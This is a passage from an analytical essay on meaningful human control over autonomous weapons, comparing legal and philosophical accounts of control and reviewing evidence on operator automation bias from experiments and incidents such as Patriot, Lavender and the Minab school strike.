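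Shany and Shereshevsky's main illustration comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, holding up his trousers, and did not shoot him, partly because of the trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky think such a decision can come from a whim as well as from compassion. They value the possibility of choosing otherwise because it leaves soldiers in charge of their own conduct and gives their targets some reason to hope. A machine that strikes everything that fits its profile removes both that control and that hope. It could also change the scale of killing, since an army might then always use all the force the law permits.

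This only partly answers the objection about shells. The commander can also decide not to launch the loitering munition, but has to decide without seeing anything like the trousers, as does a gunner firing from ten miles away. The argument applies better to a rifleman or a drone pilot with a camera than to artillery, and it applies best to attacks in which people come into view one at a time. Human discretion can also do harm, and Heller points out that anyone who counts the soldiers who showed mercy must also count those who deliberately killed civilians.

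Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of choice. Their argument is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence from states, which they think states should present in legal reviews. They also concede that the argument would weaken if engineers built machines that sometimes held back as people do, although they see few signs that any state plans to build them.

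A more serious limitation is that the argument requires only a formal power to choose. Because a soldier who feels bound to follow an AI system's recommendation can still refuse it, the argument's proponents do not extend it to decision-support systems, though they regard the accuracy of such systems as a serious separate concern. This makes the argument clear, but it demands too little. On this view, an operator who approves hundreds of targets without looking has kept the freedom not to fire, yet the word "meaningful" was supposed to exclude that kind of empty control.

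### What the Martens clause can carry

A moral argument for deliberation does not create a legal duty. Many governments and campaigners have tried to connect the two through the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and reappears in Additional Protocol I. Under the clause, custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants in cases that treaties do not cover. Mauri cites an ICRC list of more than thirty states that had invoked the clause or its content in the debate on autonomous weapons. These states usually did not explain whether their argument was legal or moral.

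Courts have used the clause to confirm results they had reached on other grounds, to support a new reading of an existing rule, and to reject the inference that anything no treaty forbids is allowed. The clause alone has not yet made any weapon unlawful, and the jurist Theodor Meron thinks it could do so only in extreme cases. Mauri goes further, suggesting that the principles may bind states directly where other law has no rule, and that humanity, as people understand it today, requires human deliberation in every use of lethal force against individuals. Mauri offers this to stimulate discussion and acknowledges that most lawyers give the clause a modest role.

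Shany and Shereshevsky also think that the principle of humanity could support a duty of human control, but they warn against relying on it. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, which used the principles of humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means against them. Important states and commentators rejected it. Lawyers who get used to drawing new rules from general principles could also use military necessity to justify attacks on a militant group's financial assets or a refusal to let relief through. Shany and Shereshevsky would rather see states write a specific rule. The Martens clause is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons must be lawful because no treaty bans them, but it is a poor substitute for a treaty.

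### The human rights case

Human rights law offers firmer support, especially outside war. Human Rights Watch bases its case on six rights and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy. The case is strongest in policing, where officers are supposed to try to talk people down before they shoot, which an automated gun on a tripod cannot do. People may also behave differently in front of a machine, and it could mistake their fear for a threat. Crowds are even harder to judge, because peaceful protesters push and shove, and some bring gas masks or mock weapons.

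The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, stated in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly. Its 2019 comment on the right to life was more cautious, advising against developing autonomous weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment" unless states have established that their use conforms with that right. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote in 2015 that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to "meaningful human control", but did not define the phrase. These comments carry authority, but they do not bind states as a treaty does.

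Other arguments for human control are weaker. Human Rights Watch argues that building autonomous weapons would require mass surveillance to supply the training data. That may be true of weapons that learn to recognise people, but not of a radar-seeking munition such as the Harpy. Armies also collect the same kind of data for decision-support systems, so requiring a person to approve each strike would not stop the collection.

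In war, the law of armed conflict normally determines which killings are arbitrary, so it is hard to see what the right to life adds for a soldier who is a lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that the law of war does not address whether a human must make the decision to kill, just as it barely covers data protection, and that human rights law can therefore govern that question even on the battlefield. Although Shany sat on the Human Rights Committee when it adopted its 2019 comment, he and Shereshevsky doubt that states will accept this reading. A military lawyer could reply that the law of war already covers the matter, since it regulates the killing of combatants in detail and lets the attacker choose among lawful weapons. The answer depends largely on whether the law of war, by having no rule about who decides, leaves the question open or permits a machine to decide.

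### Which argument supports which kind of control

The arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to a real system such as the Super aEgis II, a gun platform that South Korea uses to watch the demilitarised zone on its northern border. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) describes its two modes. In one, an operator must give the order to fire. In the other, the gun tracks intruders and fires by itself.

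If the purpose of human control is to keep attacks lawful, how much is needed depends on how well the gun can recognise someone who is surrendering or is not a fighter. If it could do so at least as well as a human sentry, nobody would need to watch it constantly. People who know the gun and the place would still have to decide where and when to switch it on, and switch it off if circumstances changed. The control needed also varies with the target and the surroundings, and it can loosen as the technology improves.

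An officer who was absent when the gun fired could still be responsible, because responsibility depends less on presence than on who chose the automatic mode, what that person knew about the gun's errors, and whether the gun kept a usable record. Strict liability could cover the accidents that remain.

Only the argument for deliberation requires the operator to order every attack. An officer who switched the gun to automatic last week has made no decision about the person walking towards it tonight. Better sensors would not change that, although saving enough lives might outweigh this objection. Operators of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, have only a fraction of a second to overrule it, but the argument barely applies there because rockets are not owed deliberation.

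Amoroso and Tamburrini reach a similar division by ranking the reasons for human control. They put the duties of attackers and the rights of victims first and weigh consequences only where neither applies. They would allow full autonomy in some defensive systems that fire at objects and prohibit it in lethal ones. They would also restrict systems that threaten peace without killing anyone directly, such as drone swarms sent against uninhabited infrastructure.

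The opposite case to the unattended border gun is an analyst who approves every target that a decision-support system proposes. The analyst is still formally free not to fire, but nobody has checked whether the attack is lawful, and the analyst knows too little to be held fairly responsible for the result. A rule that required only a human order before each strike would allow this, and would prohibit the border gun even if the gun made fewer mistakes.

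## Competing accounts of control and judgement

Control is the power to direct or stop an attack, while judgement is a person's assessment of whether the attack is lawful and right. An unattended border gun fires without human control. An analyst who automatically approves every target has the power to stop each attack but exercises no judgement.

Two variations on the commander's operation each show one defect by itself. In the case of the jammed link, the munition's camera still sends pictures, but enemy jamming blocks the operator's commands. The operator sees children in the back of the lorry that the munition is about to hit, concludes that the strike would be unlawful, and cannot call it off. In the case of the empty approval, the link works and the munition cannot strike without permission. The operator, who has approved thirty other strikes that morning, gives permission in two seconds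 without looking at the picture.

Roboticists, lawyers, philosophers and armed forces have proposed at least five accounts of what human control requires. The accounts differ on when a person must act and what that person must know, so they lead to different conclusions about these two cases.

### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, identify three roles for the human, each based on a reason for requiring control. Because attacks must be lawful, a person must act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. Because someone must answer for unlawful strikes, a person must be an "accountability attractor", whose part in the attack allows the law to hold them responsible. Because human dignity must be respected, a person must also act as a moral agent,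 so that a human, not a machine, makes the decisions affecting the lives, bodies and property of people in the conflict, including enemy soldiers.

Someone can fill one of these roles and fail in another. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but it fired on the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos was a moral agent and answered for the result, but he failed as a fail-safe, even though he had control and good reasons for his judgement.

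Ramos still opposes leaving such decisions to machines in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome in 2009, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The case supports using machines to inform the decision, but it is poor evidence that a human decision makes an attack accurate.

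### Control at the moment of attack

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranked the ways in which a person and a weapon can share an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of the scale. Applied to the commander's munition, its five levels are:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack. An operator steers the munition along the road by its camera, finds a truck and orders the strike.
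2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses. The munition sends pictures of four vehicles, and the operator picks one or none.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it. The munition proposes one truck and waits.
4. A program selects and attacks, but a supervisor can override it. The munition dives unless the operator calls it off.
5. A program selects and attacks according to goals that people set at the planning stage or at activation. The munition strikes with nobody watching.

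In Sharkey's own version, the person at the fourth level had only limited time to veto the attack. Sharkey considered the first level ideal and accepted the second only if the person had time to deliberate about each target.

The scale is easy to turn into a rule, but no single level suits every weapon. Requiring the first level everywhere would outlaw guns such as the Phalanx, which respond to incoming missiles in a few preset ways, in fairly predictable surroundings, with someone ready to shut them down. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore make the first two levels the default and would let states agree on exceptions. The third level could be enough where communications are poor, provided that people planned the target in advance or the setting is as simple as the high seas. They would accept the fourth for purely defensive systems that fire at objects. They would allow the fifth only if the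 area and time were so limited that every targeting decision could be traced to the operators.

Amoroso and Tamburrini set out an earlier, stricter version in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. It excluded the fifth level altogether and treated loitering, machine learning and swarming as reasons for more human control. Twenty square kilometres over two hours would be too much under either version, so the commander would need a link to the weapon and somebody to choose the truck.

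The jammed link shows that a weapon's level can change in flight. The munition was at level four while it had a supervisor, and moved to level five when the jamming began. This may already happen in practice. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described drones that lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to identify and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. A rule based on the levels would have to specify what a weapon must do when its link fails, because otherwise an enemy could turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one by jamming it.

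The scale ranks the operator's empty two-second approval, at level three, as more human control than a supervisor who watches the weapon closely and is ready to abort. This is a flaw, because the levels describe which step a person performs but not what the person knows or thinks about. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly allow for this by rejecting the third level as a general policy, since people tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much. Sharkey's demand for deliberation goes further, but control then depends mostly on the deliberation rather than the level.

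### Control over effects

The ICRC's account starts with what the weapon may do rather than who performs the last step. It holds that users of an autonomous weapon must be able to anticipate its effects, direct them at a military objective and limit them, but need not steer the weapon throughout. This account has a firm basis in Additional Protocol I, which prohibits as indiscriminate any attack with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

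The commander exercises most of this control before launch. He or she anticipates the weapon's effects by studying test results and traffic, directs them by setting the target profile and choosing the road, and limits them by restricting the weapon to a set boundary, two hours and a single warhead. Choosing a place without civilians is also a form of control, as is supervision where a link makes it possible.

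A shorter time limit would give the commander much more control, even without any new power over the munition after launch. At 40 kilometres an hour, a lorry can reach the area from 80 kilometres away within two hours, so the commander would need to know what might set out from any town within that distance. If the munition searched for only ten minutes, no lorry more than about seven kilometres away could arrive in time at that speed. A reconnaissance flight just before launch could then find nearly every vehicle that the munition might meet.

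Amoroso and Tamburrini call a policy of this kind "boxed autonomy", because people define the types of target, the period and the borders, and leave the rest to the weapon. They think it suits targets that planners know about and can map in advance, but not targets of opportunity. Even for known targets, the facts that justified a launch may change if civilians enter the box or the enemy acts unexpectedly. The ICRC's version partly answers this objection by requiring the commander to allow for foreseeable changes and not to launch if the limits are inadequate for them, but it cannot address changes that nobody could foresee.

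Weapons that continue to learn after deployment present a harder problem. Homeland Security News Wire points out that developers can test a fixed system on known scenarios, but the results become less certain once a system adapts to new conditions. An enemy could also use camouflage or deception to distort what it learns. Commanders cannot anticipate the effects of a weapon that no longer behaves as it did in testing, however tightly its operation is confined.

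On this account, the commander may have had control even though the link was jammed. That depends on whether the commander should have expected both the jamming and lorries carrying families. If so, the launch was wrong from the start, because the commander was relying on an ability to abort that the enemy could remove. If neither was foreseeable, the attack met the standard and the children's deaths would be a terrible accident.

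The operator's empty approval makes little difference to whether the attack was under control. If the commander chose a desert road that only army trucks use, the attack was under control before the operator pressed anything. If nobody had assessed the road, pressing the button would not have put the attack under control. Judging control by the earlier assessment is a strength when the purpose is to protect civilians, but it does not satisfy someone who thinks that human dignity requires a decision about each use of lethal force.

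### Control across the life cycle

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who has studied military targeting, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate relied on an unrealistic picture of ordinary warfare, in which one operator knows the target and controls the weapon. In a planned air strike, however, the pilot may receive coordinates and release a satellite-guided bomb without seeing the target. Colleagues have already assessed the building and the likely civilian harm, so the pilot's ignorance is not necessarily a defect.

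Others extend the process back to the weapon's design. The engineers who made the commander's munition destroy itself after a set time exercised some control over every later launch, as did the lawyers who reviewed the munition, the instructors who trained the staff, and the officers who wrote the rules for its use. The expert group also accepted in its 2019 guiding principles that human-machine interaction may take place at various stages of a weapon's life cycle.

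This account fits how armies work, but read loosely, it would put every weapon under human control, the result Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to avoid. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar complaint about what they call the Dutch "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control at the planning stage. They object that this gives the weapon unrestrained autonomy after deployment, which worries them most where civilians are present.

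Dividing control among many people also divides the relevant knowledge among them. Suppose the test engineers know that the munition sometimes mistakes long farm lorries for army trucks, and the intelligence officer knows that the harvest has begun. The commander knows neither fact, and everyone has done their job competently. The munition then strikes a farmer, although the organisation had enough information to expect it. Spreading control over many stages is acceptable only if someone with the authority to refuse the launch brings this information together beforehand.

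The jammed link becomes a design problem. The engineers could have made the munition break off its attack whenever it lost the command link, but the enemy could then have defeated it with a jammer. Whoever chose between these risks exercised control over the lorry's fate years before the strike, but could not judge this particular strike.

Ekelhof's pilot may rely on colleagues because they examined the target that the bomb will hit. The operator who gives empty approval to the munition's matches has no such colleagues to rely on, because the staff studied the road and the profile but nobody examined this lorry. Unless the staff's study of the road was good enough to make every match lawful, the operator is the last person who could examine the lorry before the strike.

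### Tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and moral responsibility. That theory holds that people control their actions when those actions come from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons, even if they could not have done otherwise.

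Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a whole system of people, devices and institutions, and set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and its possible effects, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for these.

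A system can therefore be under control while nobody is steering it, and out of control while somebody has a hand on the switch.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. The commander wants to destroy army trucks and has a strong reason to spare families. The munition measures size, shape and heat, so it would strike the lorry even if it carried children. It therefore fails the tracking condition on a public road. It might still satisfy the condition on a closed military road, because the people who closed the road have made the system as a whole responsive to the reason to spare families. Tracking thus leads to nearly the same result as the ICRC's account, but it adds an explanation of why limits on place and time count as control.

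The condition leaves open whose reasons count. A 2020 paper by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, on cars that can switch between human and automatic driving, orders reasons by how close they are to the action, from a driver's immediate intention to longer-term plans and, further away, the norms of society. A munition that did not carry out an operator's order to hit a marked ambulance would go against the closest intention but comply with the law. On this view, it could be under better human control than one that carried out the order, which is odd if control means the power to command. The theory also does not settle which level of reasons should take priority on a battlefield.

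The two conditions help to separate the defects in the test cases. With the jammed link, tracking fails because nothing in the system responds to a decisive reason to stop. Tracing may still succeed, since the commander may have understood that the link could fail and launched anyway. With the empty approval, tracking depends on whether the munition and the limits around it are good enough without the operator. The operator understood almost nothing and so cannot satisfy tracing, but the officer who assigned one person thirty strikes in a morning may.

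Later researchers have tried to make the theory easier to test. In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties for designers to check, using automated driving and hiring software as examples. For the commander's munition, the properties would require roughly the following:

- Its makers define where it may operate in moral as well as technical terms, for example "no roads on which civilians drive similar lorries".
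- The staff and the software have compatible pictures of the task, so that "military truck" doesn't mean one thing to the commander and another to the sensor.
- Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the munition justify. Two seconds and a blurred picture would not justify much.
- Explicit links, such as usable records, connect what the munition does to people who know that they are responsible for it.

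An inspector could check for records or a written limit on roads. But the properties do not specify how compatible the pictures must be or how many mistakes about lorries are too many. They are also easier to test on a road or in an office than on a battlefield, where an enemy is trying to deceive the sensors. They are useful as a list of design questions, but they don't yet provide a standard that a system can pass or fail.

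### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States avoids the word "control" in its main policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". The vagueness is partly deliberate, since the American delegation told the expert group in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context.

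People often misread the directive as requiring a human to approve each attack. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said in 2021 that the policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, corrected this reading, explaining that a person can exercise the required judgement by deciding to launch.

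The directive regulates autonomous weapons mainly through design, testing and internal approval. Engineers must test them realistically against an enemy who adapts, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further operator input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. Operator-supervised weapons that defend against missiles and similar attacks need no such approval, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

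The commander's munition would probably need senior approval. Like the expert group's Chair, the directive distinguishes between targets or formations that an operator has selected and a general class such as "military trucks", so it would treat the munition as autonomous. Once senior officials had approved it for such missions, however, the commander could launch it without a link and still comply with the directive.

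In the jammed-link case, the directive's requirement of judgement could be met, because the commander judged the attack at launch. Designers must reduce the consequences of failures, expressly including those caused by jamming, but they need not make every weapon abort when it loses contact. In the empty-approval case, the system also meets the requirement, because it allowed the operator to judge. The fault would lie with the operator, who must use the weapon with appropriate care, or with those who certified the training. This division of blame is sensible, but a rule that requires only an opportunity to judge gives an army little reason to ask whether operators have time to use it.

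The directive's wording may soon change. It was first issued in 2012, and the current published version dates from January 2023. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a January Defense Department memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement of human judgement, but the directive itself remained. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and apparently no new text had been published by early December, so it is uncertain whether the 2023 wording still reflects the department's policy.

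Congress has meanwhile considered defining the requirement by law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add specific features, including operator supervision, a means of stopping an attack and records of how the system selected targets. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

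Parts of the Senate text come from a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This combines judgement with control, so both test cases would seem to fail. But the bill qualifies the power to supervise or intervene with the words "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that a munition designed without a link needs no means of intervention, in which case the design would determine the standard it has to meet.

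### Whether the phrase is too vague to be law

With so many competing accounts, a sceptic can reasonably say that "meaningful human control" is a topic for discussion rather than a rule. In 2018 China called both "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" rather general and asked for clarification. Soldiers need to know what the law requires before they act, especially if they could go to prison for breaking it. A vague treaty would also let each government claim that its existing practice already counts as meaningful control, without changing anything.

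The official wordings partly support this fear. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, quotes a British rule requiring "appropriate human oversight" and a British policy paper that promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An officer working under all of these would still not know how much human involvement is appropriate. Diplomats have also argued for years over which of these words to use and in what order, with little effect on what operators must do.

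Vagueness alone doesn't disqualify a legal rule. Armies already train people to apply the words "excessive" and "feasible" in the rules on proportionality and precautions. But the rule of proportionality has an agreed comparison, between expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage, while the five accounts of control differ on what to assess. A tribunal could clarify a vague threshold case by case, but it would struggle if one judge counted the seconds an operator had to veto a strike while another examined the traffic within 80 kilometres.

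A treaty could reduce this problem by specifying what the phrase leaves open. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a general requirement of meaningful human control, followed by separate sections on training, on design and on control in use. Only the last would contain the default levels and their exceptions. Because the general requirement would come with a stated purpose and detailed rules, a court would need to interpret "meaningful" mainly in cases the drafters had not foreseen.

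## What makes a human decision meaningful: evidence from operators

Some accounts of control would count an operator as in control even if they approved a strike in two seconds without looking at the picture, because a person took the last step. Evidence on operators' behaviour can help show whether such approvals are rare or whether the job tends to produce them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, mainly in aviation and medicine. Much of the military evidence concerns decision-support systems, which fall outside paragraph 25, but it is still relevant to autonomous weapons because an analyst who approves names on a list does nearly the same job as an operator who approves a munition's proposed target.

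### How people take a machine's advice

One way to measure a machine's influence is to let people answer first, then give them advice and see whether they change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real ones, with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds a "team member" then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The experiment randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

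People switched after 23 per cent of the advice they received. When the advice came from AI, those least familiar with the technology switched 19 per cent of the time, those in the middle 29 per cent and the most familiar 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence among people who know a little. Participants with a perfect practice score switched after 18 per cent of AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong.

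Switching can be the right response, however, as when someone drops a wrong answer on good advice. The experiment therefore provides better evidence of who follows machine advice than of who follows it when they shouldn't.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, good or bad, cadets abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3.9 per cent and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The paper's statistical model estimates that, when the advice was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

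Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while civilians hardly distinguished between them. This is encouraging for armies that train their operators. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the study cannot show that training caused it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they trust bad advice. The 45 per cent figure looks doubtful. About half of the advice was correct by design, so the cadets received correct advice in roughly 258 of their 516 trials. They are counted as rejecting it 229 times, which would be nearly nine times in ten. The count probably includes many trials in which the cadet's first answer was already correct, so there was nothing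 to change.

Neither experiment resembles a shift in a targeting cell. No lives were at stake, the cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, and the design could not catch people who miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Working with a good machine for a long time may also make people check it less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, an operator whose weapon has proposed the right truck 99 times will be poorly prepared to notice if the hundredth is wrong.

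Automated advice also sways people in other professions, though the effect does not always last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. It also cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool, then drifted back to their old habits. A single test early in an operator's posting would therefore be a poor predictor of their decisions six months later.

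### Air defence and the shrinking job of the operator

Air-defence crews have worked with automated targeting for decades, and their accidents show how operators can fail. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews operating the American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an error in an automated decision aid started a cascade of human and machine failures, and the army's habit of leaving the system on automatic settings made the failures worse.

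The system had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. Britain's accident inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have corrected the mistake. They could have held fire, but almost nothing on their screens gave them a reason to. The US Army afterwards chose Hawley, an engineering psychologist, to lead its efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant.

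Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, looked for a pattern across 28 air-defence systems and several notorious failures, including the 2003 shootdowns and the Ukrainian airliner that Iran destroyed in January 2020. As such systems took over more of the detecting, tracking and ranking of threats, operators went from running engagements to supervising them. In a summary of the study, Bode (2021) wrote that this had "incrementally diminished" human control in specific situations. The few tasks left to operators are very hard, because they have to notice within seconds, after hours of watching, that a normally reliable system is wrong. Bode and Watts conclude that an operator needs to understand how the system chooses targets, know the situation outside it, and be able to question its decisions.

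These cases cannot show how often operators do well, because Bode and Watts studied high-profile failures. In one of them, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An operator who overrules the machine therefore does not necessarily exercise better control than one who follows its output.

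### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known allegation about approval times comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. In the extract that Longreads (2024) published, one officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male, and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". Fortune (2024) said it could not verify these accounts.

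Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, compared the two sides and found that both accept that Lavender exists, that it gathers information on suspected members of armed groups, and that a person stands between it and any strike. They disagree about what that person did.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the allegation that software selected the targets. On a page first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) call Lavender a database and say that nobody may treat a person as a target merely for appearing in it. Under the procedure the page describes, an analyst must examine the intelligence, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide on each strike. Elliott observed in 2024 that the army had not explicitly denied the reported approval time of 20 seconds, and the updated page still does not say how long approvals take.

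A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet the systems' recommendations. Two people told the *Post* that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male. The IDF replied that such tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced collateral damage.

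Kahn and colleagues cite the *Post*'s investigation when they call reports of checks lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". That goes further than the evidence allows, since some of the *Post*'s sources described no real check. But the 20-second figure remains an allegation from anonymous officers about one period of the war. Human Rights Watch wrote in September 2024 that it had not been possible to document when and where the army used these tools.

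Public figures on the pace of bombing do not show whether officers spent only 20 seconds on each target. Elliott calculates from the air force's announcements that it struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours, and estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. This would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is hasty but much longer than 20 seconds. A former US military lawyer replied under the article that no rule requires a lawyer to review every target. The *Post* put the staff of the army's target centre at about 300, and one Israeli historian estimated two strikes a minute at the height of the bombing. Even at that rate, if a third of the staff were on shift and all of them vetted targets, they could have spent 50 minutes on each one. If officers did spend 20 seconds, the number of targets alone did not force them to.

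The change in the corroboration rule may matter more than the twenty seconds spent on approval. Such a quick approval is alarming only if nobody else has checked the target. A commander could responsibly approve a strike quickly if two analysts had spent the morning confirming who the target was, just as a pilot may release a bomb on coordinates that colleagues have checked.

### Minab and the war on Iran

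On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the accounts of officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal investigation. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Planners used Palantir's Maven system, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps draw up target lists. Work on those lists took minutes instead of hours.

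The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the military's main database still listed it as part of the base. Satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst had noticed changes to the site by 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site, though the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

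The command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, had said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Nothing in the reporting contradicts this, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials blamed people for feeding Maven old data.

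That defence of the software offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on human control, because people approved the target using the same outdated record as the software. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was, judged this worse than negligence, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. None of these accounts includes how long anyone spent on the school. American doctrine includes an optional check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command used it.

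### Two sums

The first day's total allows a rough estimate of the time available for review. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleep would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers on duty throughout would have about 29 minutes per target, or about 14 minutes if two of them had to agree on each one.

The calculation cannot be used to determine how long the actual reviews took, because planners had prepared many targets before the war and an unknown number of people shared the work. It is more useful for estimating how many reviewers an army needs. If a proper check of one site takes two hours, a thousand targets need 2,000 hours of work, and finishing within a day takes about 83 reviewers working around the clock. An army with 20 reviewers must either strike fewer targets or start reviewing earlier. Software that proposes targets faster only adds to the number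 waiting for review.

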